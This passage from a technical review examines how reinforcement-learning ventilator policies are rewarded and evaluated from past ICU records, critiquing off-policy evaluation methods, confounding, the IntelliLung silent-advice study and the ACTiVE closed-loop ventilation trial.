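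### Choosing the weight by the largest shortfall

For the revised paper, the team chose $w$ and whether to give the VFD reward at the end or every hour by looking for Q-values that correlated with both VFD and the range reward. Some candidates have a stronger correlation with one and a weaker correlation with the other. A candidate is on the Pareto front if every candidate that does better on one correlation does worse on the other.

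To pick one of them, the team used Tchebycheff selection, which looks at how far each candidate falls short of the best available result on each goal:

$$\min_k\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(z_i^* - f_i(k)\big)$$

Here $f_i(k)$ is the result of candidate $k$ on goal $i$, $z_i^*$ is the best result any candidate achieves on that goal, and $\lambda_i$ is the importance of the goal. The method picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Three invented candidates show how this differs from adding up the correlations:

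| Candidate | Correlation with VFD | Correlation with range reward | Sum | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reward 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Reward 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When the two correlations are given equal importance, Tchebycheff selection picks Reward 2. No weighted average of the correlations would pick it, because Reward 1 or Reward 3 always has a higher average, of at least 0.35. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study which ways of combining goals can find every policy on the Pareto front, and they favour the Tchebycheff approach. They use it to learn policies, whereas the IntelliLung team used it to choose a reward before training the final policy.

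With this approach, someone still has to decide how much each goal matters. If VFD counts three times as much as the range reward, the largest weighted shortfalls become 0.50, 0.81 and 1.50, and Reward 1 ranks first.

According to the summary, Yousuf and colleagues found that the best candidate gave the VFD reward every hour with $w = 0.5$. The correlation with VFD rose from 0.48 to 0.56, and the correlation with the range reward stayed high. A mortality reward correlated strongly with VFD only at a weight of 100, where its correlation with the range reward fell to 0.13. This comparison is fairer than the preprint's because it covers more than one mortality weight.

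Yousuf and colleagues write in their abstract that this selection considers the clinical objectives more equitably, which is true of the two correlations. But if 0.48 is the figure without a VFD term, most of the agreement with VFD appears without rewarding it, probably because less ill patients have both better measurements and shorter stays. The selection also didn't rule out the incentive to prolong ventilation, since $w = 0.5$ is the weight in the table above.

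### Testing a policy under several weightings

Roggeveen and colleagues started from the view that nobody knows the right balance, so a good policy should hold up under several. They used 1,118 intensive-care admissions of COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands, with an average length of 12.8 days. Their policies chose binned values of PEEP and inspired oxygen every hour, and a separate action covered hours without invasive ventilation. The reward was

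$$R = w\,R_{\text{interim}} + R_{\text{final}}, \qquad w \in \{0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 8\}$$

The interim part of the reward covers oxygenation and dead space, the share of each breath that doesn't take part in gas exchange. The final part covers death, the speed of discharge and whether the patient goes home. Roggeveen and colleagues trained each policy with one value of $w$, estimated its return from past records, and then repeated the estimate with the other five values. They call this cross off-policy evaluation.

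They trained 69,120 networks and derived two policies from each. One chose the action with the highest value. The other could move PEEP and oxygen only to neighbouring bins during ventilation, which prevents sudden jumps but also rules out large changes that a clinician might need to make in an emergency. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in the first evaluation. Of those, 9,635 (56%) also passed the second, while the other 44% had performed well in the first only because of the weighting used to judge them.

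Suppose a policy scores 10 points higher than the physicians on the interim part of the reward and 5 points lower on the final part. With a weight of $w = 1$ on the interim part, the policy appears to gain 5 points overall, but with $w = 0.25$ it loses 2.5. Testing both weights shows that the policy improves gas exchange but worsens final outcomes.

Testing six weightings is a weaker check than it seems. The reward is linear in $w$, so a policy that truly gains at both 0.25 and 8 must also gain at every value in between. A policy can gain at all six weightings and still worsen patients' final outcomes, for example if it improves the interim part by 10 and worsens the final part by 2. Reporting the two parts separately would reveal this.

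Changing the weight also can't expose a flaw shared by every version of the reward. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the appendix with the exact scores, gives a patient 3 interim points an hour while the ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to the inspired oxygen fraction is above 300. If such a patient leaves intensive care on day 5 instead of day 2, the later discharge lowers the reward by 50 points, but the three extra days add $216w$ points, which is 54 even at $w = 0.25$. Before discounting, the longer stay therefore scores higher at all six weightings.

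The Dutch reward handles early death better than IntelliLung's. The penalty for a death in intensive care is 300 points within 72 hours, 200 between days 3 and 7, and 100 between days 7 and 28. After 28 days it returns to 200, so a death on day 27 scores better than one on day 29. The appendix also lists a penalty for a rise of more than 20% in the oxygen ratio. This makes sense only if "relative change" means the old value minus the new one, so that the penalty applies to a fall. The sign is worth checking before reusing the formula.

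With so many policies compared, one may also score well by chance. About 335 admissions were available for testing, and a policy that happens to suit those patients may look good under several weightings. The second evaluation changes the reward but uses the same patients, so it offers little protection against this.

Roggeveen and colleagues also inspected the policies. One model with good results in both evaluations gave unusually low values to a PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen, so its policy would rarely recommend that combination. They thought this bias could rule out clinical use. The policy they describe as optimal often favoured high PEEP or high oxygen but not both, although ARDS protocols commonly raise the two together. This might be a useful discovery, or it might result from a flaw in the reward.

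One proposal is to show clinicians the difference between the critic's value estimates for the policy's action and for their own, with an alert when the difference changes suddenly. This could draw attention to a patient whose condition has changed. However, if the critic overestimates the value of an unfamiliar setting, the difference will look like an opportunity to improve care.

An outside standard can help compare rewards. For example, the extubation guidelines that Chang and Kuo used apply equally to all seven algorithms and five reward configurations they compared, as long as none of the rewards already includes the guidelines.

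### Leaving the balance to the user

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, let the user choose after training how to balance goals that can conflict, such as survival and a short stay. Their policies, written $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$, take the user's preference $\lambda$ as an extra input, so a hospital could change $\lambda$ without training a new policy.

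One study compared three such methods with three conventional ones on MIMIC-IV, estimating their performance from past records. The most flexible was PEDA DT, a version of the decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the patient's history and the result the user asks for. Its flexibility doesn't show that it would treat patients better, and the study didn't test any of the methods on patients.

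Roggeveen and colleagues similarly suggest including patients' own preferences, since one person may care most about survival and another about quality of life. This is a good reason to keep the choice open. But a patient or doctor can learn very little about what they are choosing from a number such as $\lambda = 0.6$.

Take the two policies from the earlier example, with 84% survival and 10 days for the first, and 80% and 8 days for the second. Suppose these are average stays and the program scores each policy as

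$$\lambda \times \text{survival} - (1-\lambda) \times \frac{\text{days}}{28}$$

The first policy scores higher at $\lambda = 0.7$, and the second scores higher at $\lambda = 0.6$. The second policy shortens the average stay by two days but has four more deaths per hundred patients, so a user who sets $\lambda$ to 0.6, thinking this gives survival priority, has accepted those deaths in exchange for shorter stays. At $\lambda = 0$ the reward depends only on length of stay, so an early death counts as a success.

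The data also limit which preferences a policy can serve. The clinicians in the records presumably put survival far ahead of a short stay, so the records will contain few decisions made with very different priorities. The program will still recommend settings for those priorities, but with less evidence behind them. Users would be better off choosing from estimates of survival and length of stay, each shown with its uncertainty, than moving a slider for $\lambda$.

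## What past records can show about a new policy

Developers usually support a learned ventilator policy with an estimate of its performance from old records. On a 2024 poster, Yousuf and Li, two of the IntelliLung developers, wrote that their policy "outperforms clinicians" at making ventilation safer and shorter. Eghbali and colleagues describe ConformalDQN as increasing 90-day survival, although no patient received its settings. Critics respond that these estimates are least reliable where a policy departs from clinicians' choices, as it must to do better than they do.

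Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. Most ventilator studies use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), importance weighting, or both.

### Fitted Q-evaluation step by step

FQE trains a critic for a single policy $\pi$ that no longer changes. The critic $Q_0$ starts at zero for every state and action. In round $k$, the program computes a target for each recorded hour:

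$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_k(s', \pi(s'))$$

For the last hour of an episode, the target is just the reward. The program then fits a new critic $Q_{k+1}$ to these targets and starts the next round. When the values stop changing, it averages them over the first hour of every episode, using the policy's own choice of settings:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q^\pi(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big]$$

In an invented three-hour stay, the hourly rewards are −0.25, −0.08 and −0.17, and the policy agrees with the clinician throughout. After one round, the critic's values are the three rewards. After the second, the value for the middle hour is −0.08 + 0.99 × (−0.17) = −0.25. After the third, the value for the first hour is −0.25 + 0.99 × (−0.25) = −0.50, which is the discounted total for the stay.

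Now suppose the policy would have chosen a different setting in the middle hour. The program can't use what happened to this patient afterwards, so it uses the critic's value for the other setting, which comes from other patients. If that value is −0.05, the estimate for the first hour rises from −0.50 to −0.30. This makes the policy look better than the clinician, but the whole improvement depends on one value that can't be checked against this patient's record.

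Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) doesn't take a maximum over actions in its target, so it doesn't favor overrated actions the way Q-learning does. But the policy it evaluates already came from training that does favor them. An evaluation critic trained on similar records with a similar network may overrate the same settings.

Yousuf and colleagues used a distributional form of FQE in their June 2025 preprint. Its critic predicts a set of quantiles of the return, such as the value that 5% of patients would fall below, and its target for each quantile comes from the predicted quantiles for the next hour. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, the program minimises

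$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big)$$

where $u$ is the target minus the prediction. At $\tau = 0.05$, a prediction that is too high costs 19 times as much as one that is equally far too low, which pushes the prediction down towards the worst outcomes.

The quantiles can show a danger that isn't visible in the average. A policy with a return of −7 for every patient has the same average as one with −4 for nine patients in ten and −34 for the tenth. The quantiles describe how much outcomes differ between patients, not how far off the estimate might be because the data are sparse. The preprint also gives only one number per policy, so its readers can't see the worst outcomes.

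FQE also has a mathematical weakness. In *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) note that existing theory usually relies on Bellman completeness, which means that whenever the network can represent one round's critic, it can also represent the exact targets for the next round. In practice this condition often fails, and each round then adds error that later rounds carry forward.

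They trace the problem to a mismatch between two averages. The theory guarantees that errors shrink from round to round when averaged over the states and actions the new policy would produce, but ordinary FQE minimises the average error over the clinicians' data. Suppose 99% of the records for some kind of patient have a PEEP of 5, where the critic is off by 0.1, and 1% have a PEEP of 10, where it is off by 2. The root-mean-square error is 0.22 over the records, but 1.42 for a policy that chooses a PEEP of 10 half the time.

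Their remedy is to give more weight in the fitting to the hours that resemble what the new policy would produce. That should help when such hours are rare, but it can't help when the records contain none, for example if the policy would choose a PEEP of 10 and no patient ever received it.

### Importance weighting over a 97-hour stay

Importance weighting avoids the critic. It uses the actual returns of recorded episodes and counts an episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The weight of an episode is

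$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy. If clinicians chose 40% oxygen half the time in some state and the new policy would choose it 90% of the time, that hour multiplies the weight by 1.8.

Many learned policies always recommend one setting for a given state. The weight then becomes zero as soon as the clinician chose anything else, even for an hour. If the policy matches the clinician with probability 0.8 each hour, independently, the chance of matching through a stay of 97 hours, the mean length of an IntelliLung episode, is

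$$0.8^{97} \approx 4 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4 in 10 billion. The IntelliLung test set has roughly 2,600 episodes, so the expected number of usable long stays is practically zero. Even at 95% agreement per hour, only about 0.7% of 97-hour stays would remain. A four-hour stay has a 41% chance of surviving the filter at 80% agreement, so an estimate from the remaining episodes would mostly describe patients who needed the ventilator briefly.

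*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Importance weighting is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of decisions. FQE avoids that growth, but its users have to choose network and training settings without a record of the new policy's true return to check them against.

Fewer and coarser decisions make weighting workable. Liu and colleagues used only the first 48 hours of ventilation, mostly in four-hour steps, and 18 possible actions. With 80% agreement over 12 steps, about 7% of stays would match completely, or some 350 of their 5,105 patients from MIMIC-IV. They also used a form of weighting that counts each reward only by the decisions up to that point and divides by the total weight:

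$$\hat V = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_n w_{n,t}\, r_{n,t}}{\sum_n w_{n,t}}$$

Here $n$ indexes the patients and $w_{n,t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. Dividing by the total weight greatly reduces variance but introduces a bias that disappears only as the number of patients grows, although Liu and colleagues call the method unbiased.

### The IntelliLung estimates

These are the results of the preprint's main comparison, which used distributional FQE. Higher scores are better on both measures. Policy coverage shows how closely a policy keeps to the clinicians' data.

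| Policy | Estimated return | Policy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not given |
| HybridIQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| FactoredCQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

All three learned policies have a higher estimated return than the clinicians. Over a 97-hour stay, an extra 0.01 of reward per hour adds about 0.62 to the return. HybridIQL's lead of 1.93 is therefore equivalent to about 0.03 more reward per hour, or to having carbon dioxide within its limits in one more hour out of five. HybridEDAC's lead of 5.81 would require the same improvement in more than half of all hours.

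The more a policy departs from the records, the better it appears. HybridEDAC may have found better treatments because it had more freedom to depart from clinicians' habits, or its critic may have overrated settings that few patients received. FQE can't show which explanation is right, because it is prone to the same error. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that FQE can overestimate values when the distribution shift is large, and they consider HybridIQL the policy that clinicians are most likely to accept.

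FQE failed visibly on most of the converted policies described earlier. Researchers can at least see the failure when an estimate diverges, but an estimate that settles 3 points too high would show no such sign of error and would look much like the HybridEDAC result.

The preprint's table has no error bars and omits a simple check on FQE. One can calculate the clinicians' true average return without a critic by adding up the discounted rewards in each recorded episode and taking the mean. If that mean were about −8.8, it would show that FQE works at least for the policy that produced the data.

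For the revised results, this report has only rankings, taken from a machine-written summary of the newer paper by Yousuf and colleagues. Plain conservative Q-learning had the highest estimated return and the lowest coverage, which the summary attributes to severe overestimation. The version with a factored critic and a restricted list had a slightly lower return and much better coverage. HybridEDAC had the higher return of the two hybrid methods but low coverage, while HybridIQL had the best coverage of all the methods.

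In the preprint, the binned method had a higher estimated return than HybridIQL (−5.42 against −6.90), but in the summary HybridIQL ranks higher. The reward, the coverage measure and the training settings also changed, so this isn't a failed replication, but the preprint's estimates are weak evidence about which method is better.

### Choosing a winner by its own score

For each algorithm, Yousuf and colleagues kept the 10% of saved versions (checkpoints) with the best coverage, then chose the one with the highest estimated return.

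The first step is meant to exclude policies whose value estimates are unreliable, but its threshold is relative, so it keeps the best tenth of HybridEDAC's checkpoints even if all of them are far from the records. The chosen checkpoint still had a coverage of −38.13.

The second step inflates the reported return. Suppose 20 checkpoints pass the first step, each is exactly as good as the clinicians at −8.83, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 will be about 1.87 too high on average:

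$$-8.83 + 1.87 = -6.96$$

That is almost HybridIQL's −6.90, even though the policies are no improvement. The numbers of checkpoints and the size of the errors are invented, and checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, which reduces the effect. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the inflation would be only 0.37. Without error bars, we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The effect is likely to be larger for HybridEDAC, whose results varied widely between configurations in the revised study.

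The usual protection against luck is to choose the checkpoint on one group of patients and estimate its return on another. The preprint describes training and test patients but no third group for making this choice. Peine and colleagues guarded against luck in another way when evaluating VentAI, building 500 models and comparing a lower bound on VentAI's return with an upper bound on the clinicians'. These bounds account for random variation between models, but not for an error that all 500 share.

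### When sicker patients receive more oxygen

The most serious of these shared errors is confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, the recorded state might not distinguish 500 moderately ill patients from 500 severely ill ones. Clinicians can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, and they give most of the severely ill patients more oxygen.

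| Patients | 40% oxygen | 80% oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 400 patients, 40 die (10%) | 100 patients, 10 die (10%) |
| Severely ill | 100 patients, 50 die (50%) | 400 patients, 160 die (40%) |
| All | 500 patients, 90 die (18%) | 500 patients, 170 die (34%) |

In this example, 80% oxygen makes no difference to the moderately ill and saves one in ten of the severely ill. But in the bottom row it appears to nearly double the death rate.

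An algorithm given only the bottom row learns to give everyone 40% oxygen. FQE predicts that 18% of patients would then die, which is 80 fewer deaths per thousand than the clinicians' 26%. The true figure would be 30%, the average of 10% and 50%, which is 40 more deaths per thousand than under the clinicians.

Importance weighting keeps the 500 patients who received 40% oxygen, counts each one twice, and gives the same wrong answer of 18%. The coverage score doesn't reveal the error, because half of all patients received 40% oxygen and the policy looks well supported.

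Matching looks for similar patients who received the recommended setting. It would pair severely ill patients with moderately ill ones, because their recorded states look alike. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* uses this kind of evaluation and finds that a simple decision tree performs about as well as deep reinforcement learning. Matching is easier to inspect than a neural network because a doctor can look at the matched patients. The doctor may notice that some of them were much less ill, but only if the records contain a clue.

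This objection became prominent with the AI Clinician, a program that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. ICCN's *From Average to Individual*, a newsletter essay, reports that the program's developers found that patients did better when doctors' decisions matched its recommendations. The essay calls the later critiques serious because both training and evaluation relied on retrospective data.

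In the oxygen example, 18% of patients whose treatment matches the policy die, compared with 34% of the others, even though following the policy would kill people. Liu and colleagues present similar evidence for ventilator settings. Their plot of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual settings is V-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two agree. They interpret this as a sign that the policy is effective, but the pattern could equally arise because clinicians use unusual settings for patients who are doing badly.

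Because any single method is open to doubt, they use several, and they also include measures of illness severity in the state. The severity measures are more valuable. In the oxygen example, recording severity would let FQE find the correct 30%, provided there were enough patients in each cell. Adding more evaluation methods would not, because FQE, weighting, matching and the V-shaped plot all go wrong when severity is missing.

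### Sedation, consciousness and diagnosis

The state variables listed in the IntelliLung preprint don't include sedation, level of consciousness or diagnosis. Yousuf and colleagues chose variables partly because all three databases had them, which let them include more patients. As a result, the critic can't adjust for some of the main reasons patients stay on a ventilator.

A patient who is unconscious after a drug overdose but has healthy lungs needs little PEEP or oxygen, and may be ready to have the tube out as soon as the drug wears off. A patient with severe pneumonia may need weeks on the ventilator. Blood gases show only part of this difference, because good settings can bring both patients' blood gases into the normal range. The critic may then overestimate the value of low PEEP because the first patient recovered quickly.

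Sedation is similarly a confounder, because it affects both the ventilator settings and when a patient comes off the ventilator. The settings depend partly on how a patient breathes against the machine, which sedation changes. When Liu and colleagues tested which measurements best predicted clinicians' ventilator settings in their data, a standard score of agitation and sedation was among the top ten. Clinicians are also reluctant to remove the tube from a deeply sedated patient, who may not breathe enough or keep the airway clear. That affects the number of ventilator-free days, which is part of IntelliLung's reward.

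We don't know how large the resulting error is. One could get an idea of its size by adding sedation scores and diagnoses for the patients whose records include them, then checking whether the policies' estimated returns change. If HybridIQL kept its lead of 1.93, that would be better evidence than a higher score from another algorithm.

### Training on two databases and testing on a third

A policy may learn the peculiarities of one hospital, such as its charting habits. According to the summary, Yousuf and colleagues checked for this by training on eICU and HiRID and testing on MIMIC-IV. HybridIQL did best, and its coverage was higher than the clinicians'. MIMIC-IV supplies only 12% of the hours by the preprint's counts, which leaves a large training set and a test set of about 1,600 episodes.

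Testing a policy on records from other hospitals is harder than testing it on held-back patients from the same ones. In Liu and colleagues' samples, 31.1% of MIMIC-IV patients died in hospital, compared with 18.2% in eICU. They trained their policy on eICU, and its estimated reduction in mortality was 2.2 percentage points there and 1.5 in MIMIC-IV. As a share of the death rate under clinicians' care, the benefit fell from about 15% to 5%. VentAI showed no such decline. Its estimated return was 83.3 in MIMIC-III and 84.1 in eICU, though the MIMIC-III data covered deaths within 90 days and the eICU data only deaths in hospital.

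Testing a policy on a second database can't reveal confounding that both databases share. Doctors everywhere give more oxygen to patients who are short of it, so the policy in the oxygen example would look good on data from both Boston and Bern. The test is therefore useful for rejecting a policy that works only on its own hospital's data, but passing it is weaker evidence that a policy is better than clinicians.

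### Estimates compared with known outcomes

The clinicians' own results can help check an evaluation, because the records contain their patients' actual outcomes. Two studies published enough figures for a rough check.

| Measure | Clinicians, in the comparison | Clinicians, from recorded outcomes | Learned policy, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, deaths in eICU | 14.3% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
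| Liu and colleagues, deaths in MIMIC-IV | 30.6% | 31.1% | 29.1% |
| VentAI, return in MIMIC-III | 51.1 | about 71 | 83.3 |

Liu and colleagues give two different death rates for the same eICU patients under clinicians' care. The rate they use to compare clinicians with their policy is 3.9 percentage points lower than the rate in their description of the patients. They don't explain this gap, which is larger than the 2.2-point improvement they claim for the policy. The gap may come from how they converted returns into death rates or weighted the patients.

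The reported margins of error are also far too small. The 95% interval for the policy's death rate in eICU is 12.07–12.13%. Counting deaths among 21,595 patients would leave an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points either way, and predicting deaths under a policy that nobody followed can hardly be more precise than counting deaths that occurred.

Peine and colleagues state that a return of 93.64 in VentAI's validation data was 22.6 points better than the clinicians' observed behaviour, which puts the clinicians' return at about 71. This roughly fits the 90-day death rate of 15.8%, which would give a return of 68.4 if survival counts +100 and death −100. With 71 as the baseline, VentAI's estimated lead over the clinicians shrinks from 32 points to 12.

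Two of the example patients died, a 46-year-old man with kidney failure and an 82-year-old man with fluid around his lungs. Both have a recorded reward of −100, but the VentAI policy's estimated returns for them are +96 and +98. Ignoring discounting, those returns correspond to survival chances of 98% and 99%. Changing three ventilator settings is very unlikely to have made survival nearly certain for both men, so these figures are better evidence of overestimation than of good treatment.

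Liu and colleagues also evaluated a policy that picks one of the 18 actions at random. In eICU, its estimated death rate was 15.2%, only 0.9 points above the clinicians', and it kept blood oxygen and blood pressure in their target ranges slightly more often than the clinicians did. Perhaps the choice among these settings matters little for the average patient over two days. If so, no policy can gain much. Otherwise, the evaluation misses most of the harm that random settings would do, and there is no reason to trust its estimate of a two-point gain.

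The two policies also tend towards opposite settings. VentAI favoured smaller breaths than clinicians did and more often raised PEEP above 5 cmH2O. Liu and colleagues' policy more often chose low PEEP and large breaths, at every level of illness severity. Both studies used eICU, and in both the learned policy appeared to outperform the clinicians.

The patients and rewards differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues argue that small breaths with high PEEP may not suit everyone. Their reward could also explain the advice, since it favours a blood pressure of 70–80 mmHg, and lower PEEP lets more blood return to the heart. Still, a doctor couldn't act on both estimates, because one favours smaller breaths and the other larger ones. For patients with ARDS, the randomised ARMA trial showed that smaller breaths are better, so researchers could use it to test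 their evaluation methods. If an FQE critic rates 12 ml/kg above 6 for patients like those in the trial, it is wrong, whatever return it estimates for a new policy.

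## What prospective studies have tested

In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure and then follow new patients. The most cautious way to test ventilator advice is to hide a program's recommendations from everyone at the bedside. Researchers can also show the advice to clinicians and record how they respond. To find out whether the program improves patient outcomes, researchers have to randomly assign patients to care with or without it and compare the results.

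Ventilation policies learned by offline reinforcement learning seem to have been tested prospectively only with their recommendations hidden from clinicians. As of October 2026, no randomised trial of such a policy appears to have reported results.

### Hidden recommendations in the IntelliLung study

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, by Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 530 adults whom doctors expect to keep on a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The program receives each patient's measurements as they arrive and stores its recommendations where the staff can't see them. Recruitment began in May 2025, and the team expects to finish at the end of 2027.

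Syfrah (2024), a website that copies trial registrations, lists five sites for the study (NCT06595602). In April 2026, Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, while Genoa and Madrid had not started. The protocol, published in September, includes four intensive-care units and lists ethics approval for every site except Genoa.

The program is a factored conservative Q-learning model, which uses the binned method of the first view. The team trained it on 22 April 2025. The study therefore doesn't test HybridIQL, the policy that Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians were most likely to accept. Before deployment, doctors compared how often the program and the clinicians chose each bin. Such a comparison can miss settings given to the wrong patients, as the earlier PEEP and oxygen example showed. The team plans to publish its full validation separately.

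The primary outcome is agreement, which the team calculates for each patient and each setting $k$:

$$A_k = \frac{\text{time in which the clinician's setting } k \text{ lies in the recommended range}}{\text{time for which the program was running}}$$

The settings are PEEP, inspired oxygen, respiratory rate, and either tidal volume or inspiratory pressure, depending on the mode. Theilen and colleagues expect to estimate the median agreement to within 2.4 percentage points for PEEP, 2.9 for respiratory rate and 6.8 for oxygen. They do not specify what level of agreement would count as success.

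The study is a good test of whether the program works on live data. Researchers can clean old records before training, but at the bedside the program has to handle gaps and faulty readings. Even complete data can cause trouble, because they differ from much of the training data. Driving pressure was available at only 61% of time points in the eICU records, though at nearly all of them in HiRID. Running the program without showing clinicians its recommendations can expose missing inputs or absurd recommendations before anyone relies on them. Theilen and colleagues use "validation" to mean this technical check and leave the effect on patients to later trials.

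### Why agreement can't show benefit

Imagine 100 hours of ventilation in which clinicians give protective breaths for 40 hours and breaths that are too large for the other 60. Three programs make recommendations:

| Recommendation | Agreement | Effect if clinicians followed it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinicians' own choice in every hour | 100% | None |
| Protective breaths in every hour | 40% | Better care in 60 hours |
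| Protective breaths in the same 40 hours, even larger breaths in the other 60 | 40% | Worse care in 60 hours |

The program that copies clinicians perfectly gets the highest agreement score but doesn't improve care, while the best and worst programs get the same score. Theilen and colleagues accept much of this, writing that full agreement is "neither anticipated nor necessarily desirable" and that some disagreements may show the program recommending safer care. That's reasonable, but without a threshold for success, almost any result could be read in the program's favour, with high agreement taken as competence and low agreement as an improvement on current practice.

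Agreement with clinicians should also be compared with that of a simple rule that uses no information about the patient. In the training data, PEEP averaged 6.6 cmH2O with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the values were normally distributed, a rule that always recommended 4 to 8 cmH2O would match the clinicians about 55% of the time.

A rule that repeats the current setting would do better still. In one trial of ventilator advice, patients under usual care typically had about one change of PEEP a day, so recommending the previous hour's PEEP would match the actual setting in roughly 95% of hours. IntelliLung's program may be able to do something similar, but it is unclear whether it receives the current PEEP and inspired oxygen as inputs. The protocol includes both in its table of state variables, unlike the June 2025 preprint, but labels them "action parameters". The planned analysis does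 not compare the program with either kind of simple rule.

Separate scores for each setting can also hide bad combinations. If each of the four settings matches in 70% of hours, all four could match together in anywhere from 0 to 70% of hours, or in 24% if the matches are independent. The share of hours in which all four settings match would therefore be worth reporting.

Some of the secondary outcomes are more informative. The team will record whether the program and the clinicians change a setting in the same direction, how far apart they are, and how long clinicians take to make a change the program has already proposed. If the program recommends more PEEP at 8:00 and the clinicians raise it at 11:00, the program may have detected a problem three hours early, or the patient may not have needed the change until 11:00.

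The study also counts a "missed opportunity" for protective ventilation when the tidal volume is above 8 ml/kg and PEEP is below 5 cmH2O. This leaves out a patient who receives 12 ml/kg at a PEEP of exactly 5 cmH2O, a common starting value.

Theilen and colleagues will compare deaths and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement, an analysis they call exploratory. Stable patients probably receive standard settings that are easy to predict, so they would have both high agreement and better survival even if the advice were worthless. The V-shaped mortality plot of Liu and colleagues has the same problem. Staff in the new study record sedation, level of consciousness and many diagnoses, and adjusting for these would remove some of the confounding that remains with the old records.

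Hidden advice also never changes a patient's treatment, so the study can't observe anyone after a day of the program's own settings.

### Automated ventilation in the ACTiVE trial

Randomised trials of other computer systems show that improving outcomes is difficult. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which tested INTELLiVENT-ASV in seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. INTELLiVENT-ASV is a closed-loop system, meaning that the ventilator changes its own settings in response to the patient.

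The system uses formulas rather than rules learned from hospital records. It finds the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work for the amount of ventilation needed, and adjusts it to the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. It sets oxygen and PEEP according to blood oxygen saturation. Clinicians choose the targets and can override them.

An earlier meta-analysis found that closed-loop systems shortened ventilation, though NEJM Clinician notes that most of its studies were small or came from units with variable practices. ACTiVE randomised 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201. Nearly all the others were excluded because the researchers could not obtain written consent afterwards. The figures below come from the trial report and The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of it, *ACTiVE*.

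| Outcome | Closed-loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days at day 28 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, such as turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.06). Its direction seems to differ from that of the medians because it compares the whole distribution, not just the midpoint. Deaths and survivors' time on the ventilator both slightly favoured conventional care, which is consistent with the odds ratio if a ratio below 1 means fewer ventilator-free days. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were those in the last two rows of the table after correction for multiple comparisons.

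The closed-loop group did have better "ventilation quality", a rating of whether settings and measurements fell into zones that the researchers had defined in advance. Its odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high. But only 13% of patients, about 156 people, had enough data for this rating, and they may not represent the rest.

The result leaves open a benefit of a day or so from automation, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of ventilation are equivalent. According to the *ACTiVE statistical analysis plan* (2025), the trial was designed to show that automation was superior, with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 days, assuming a standard deviation of 9 days. If 37% of patients score zero and the others average 23, the standard deviation is at least 11, and the chance of detecting such a gain falls to about 65%.

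### What ACTiVE means for the choice of reward

ACTiVE suggests that a policy trained on range rewards could keep measurements within limits without getting anyone off the ventilator sooner, provided the quality ratings hold for the other 87% of patients. An algorithm trained on VFD rewards will also struggle if better ventilation changes the number of ventilator-free days too little for a trial of 1,201 patients to detect, because it has to learn the difference from old records, where clinicians didn't assign the settings at random.

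Ventilator settings can affect ventilator-free days (VFD), since patients given smaller breaths in ARMA had more of them. Treatment differed much less between the two groups in ACTiVE, because the conventional group also had a protocol that limited breaths to 6–8 ml/kg, and staff in both groups checked at least three times a day whether the tube could come out. About a quarter of the ACTiVE patients were on a ventilator because of cardiac arrest and another quarter because of a neurological problem, so changes in ventilator settings may have had little influence on when they recovered.

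The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff. That is plausible for learned policies too, but these hospitals are also the least likely to resemble the ones that supplied the training data.

### Advice that clinicians could refuse

DeVENT, a trial in the United Kingdom, France and Austria, tested advice from a physiological model in 95 patients with ARDS. The system fits equations for gas exchange and lung mechanics to each patient, simulates the effects of possible settings, and recommends a change. The researchers connected the system to every patient but turned on its advice for only 48.

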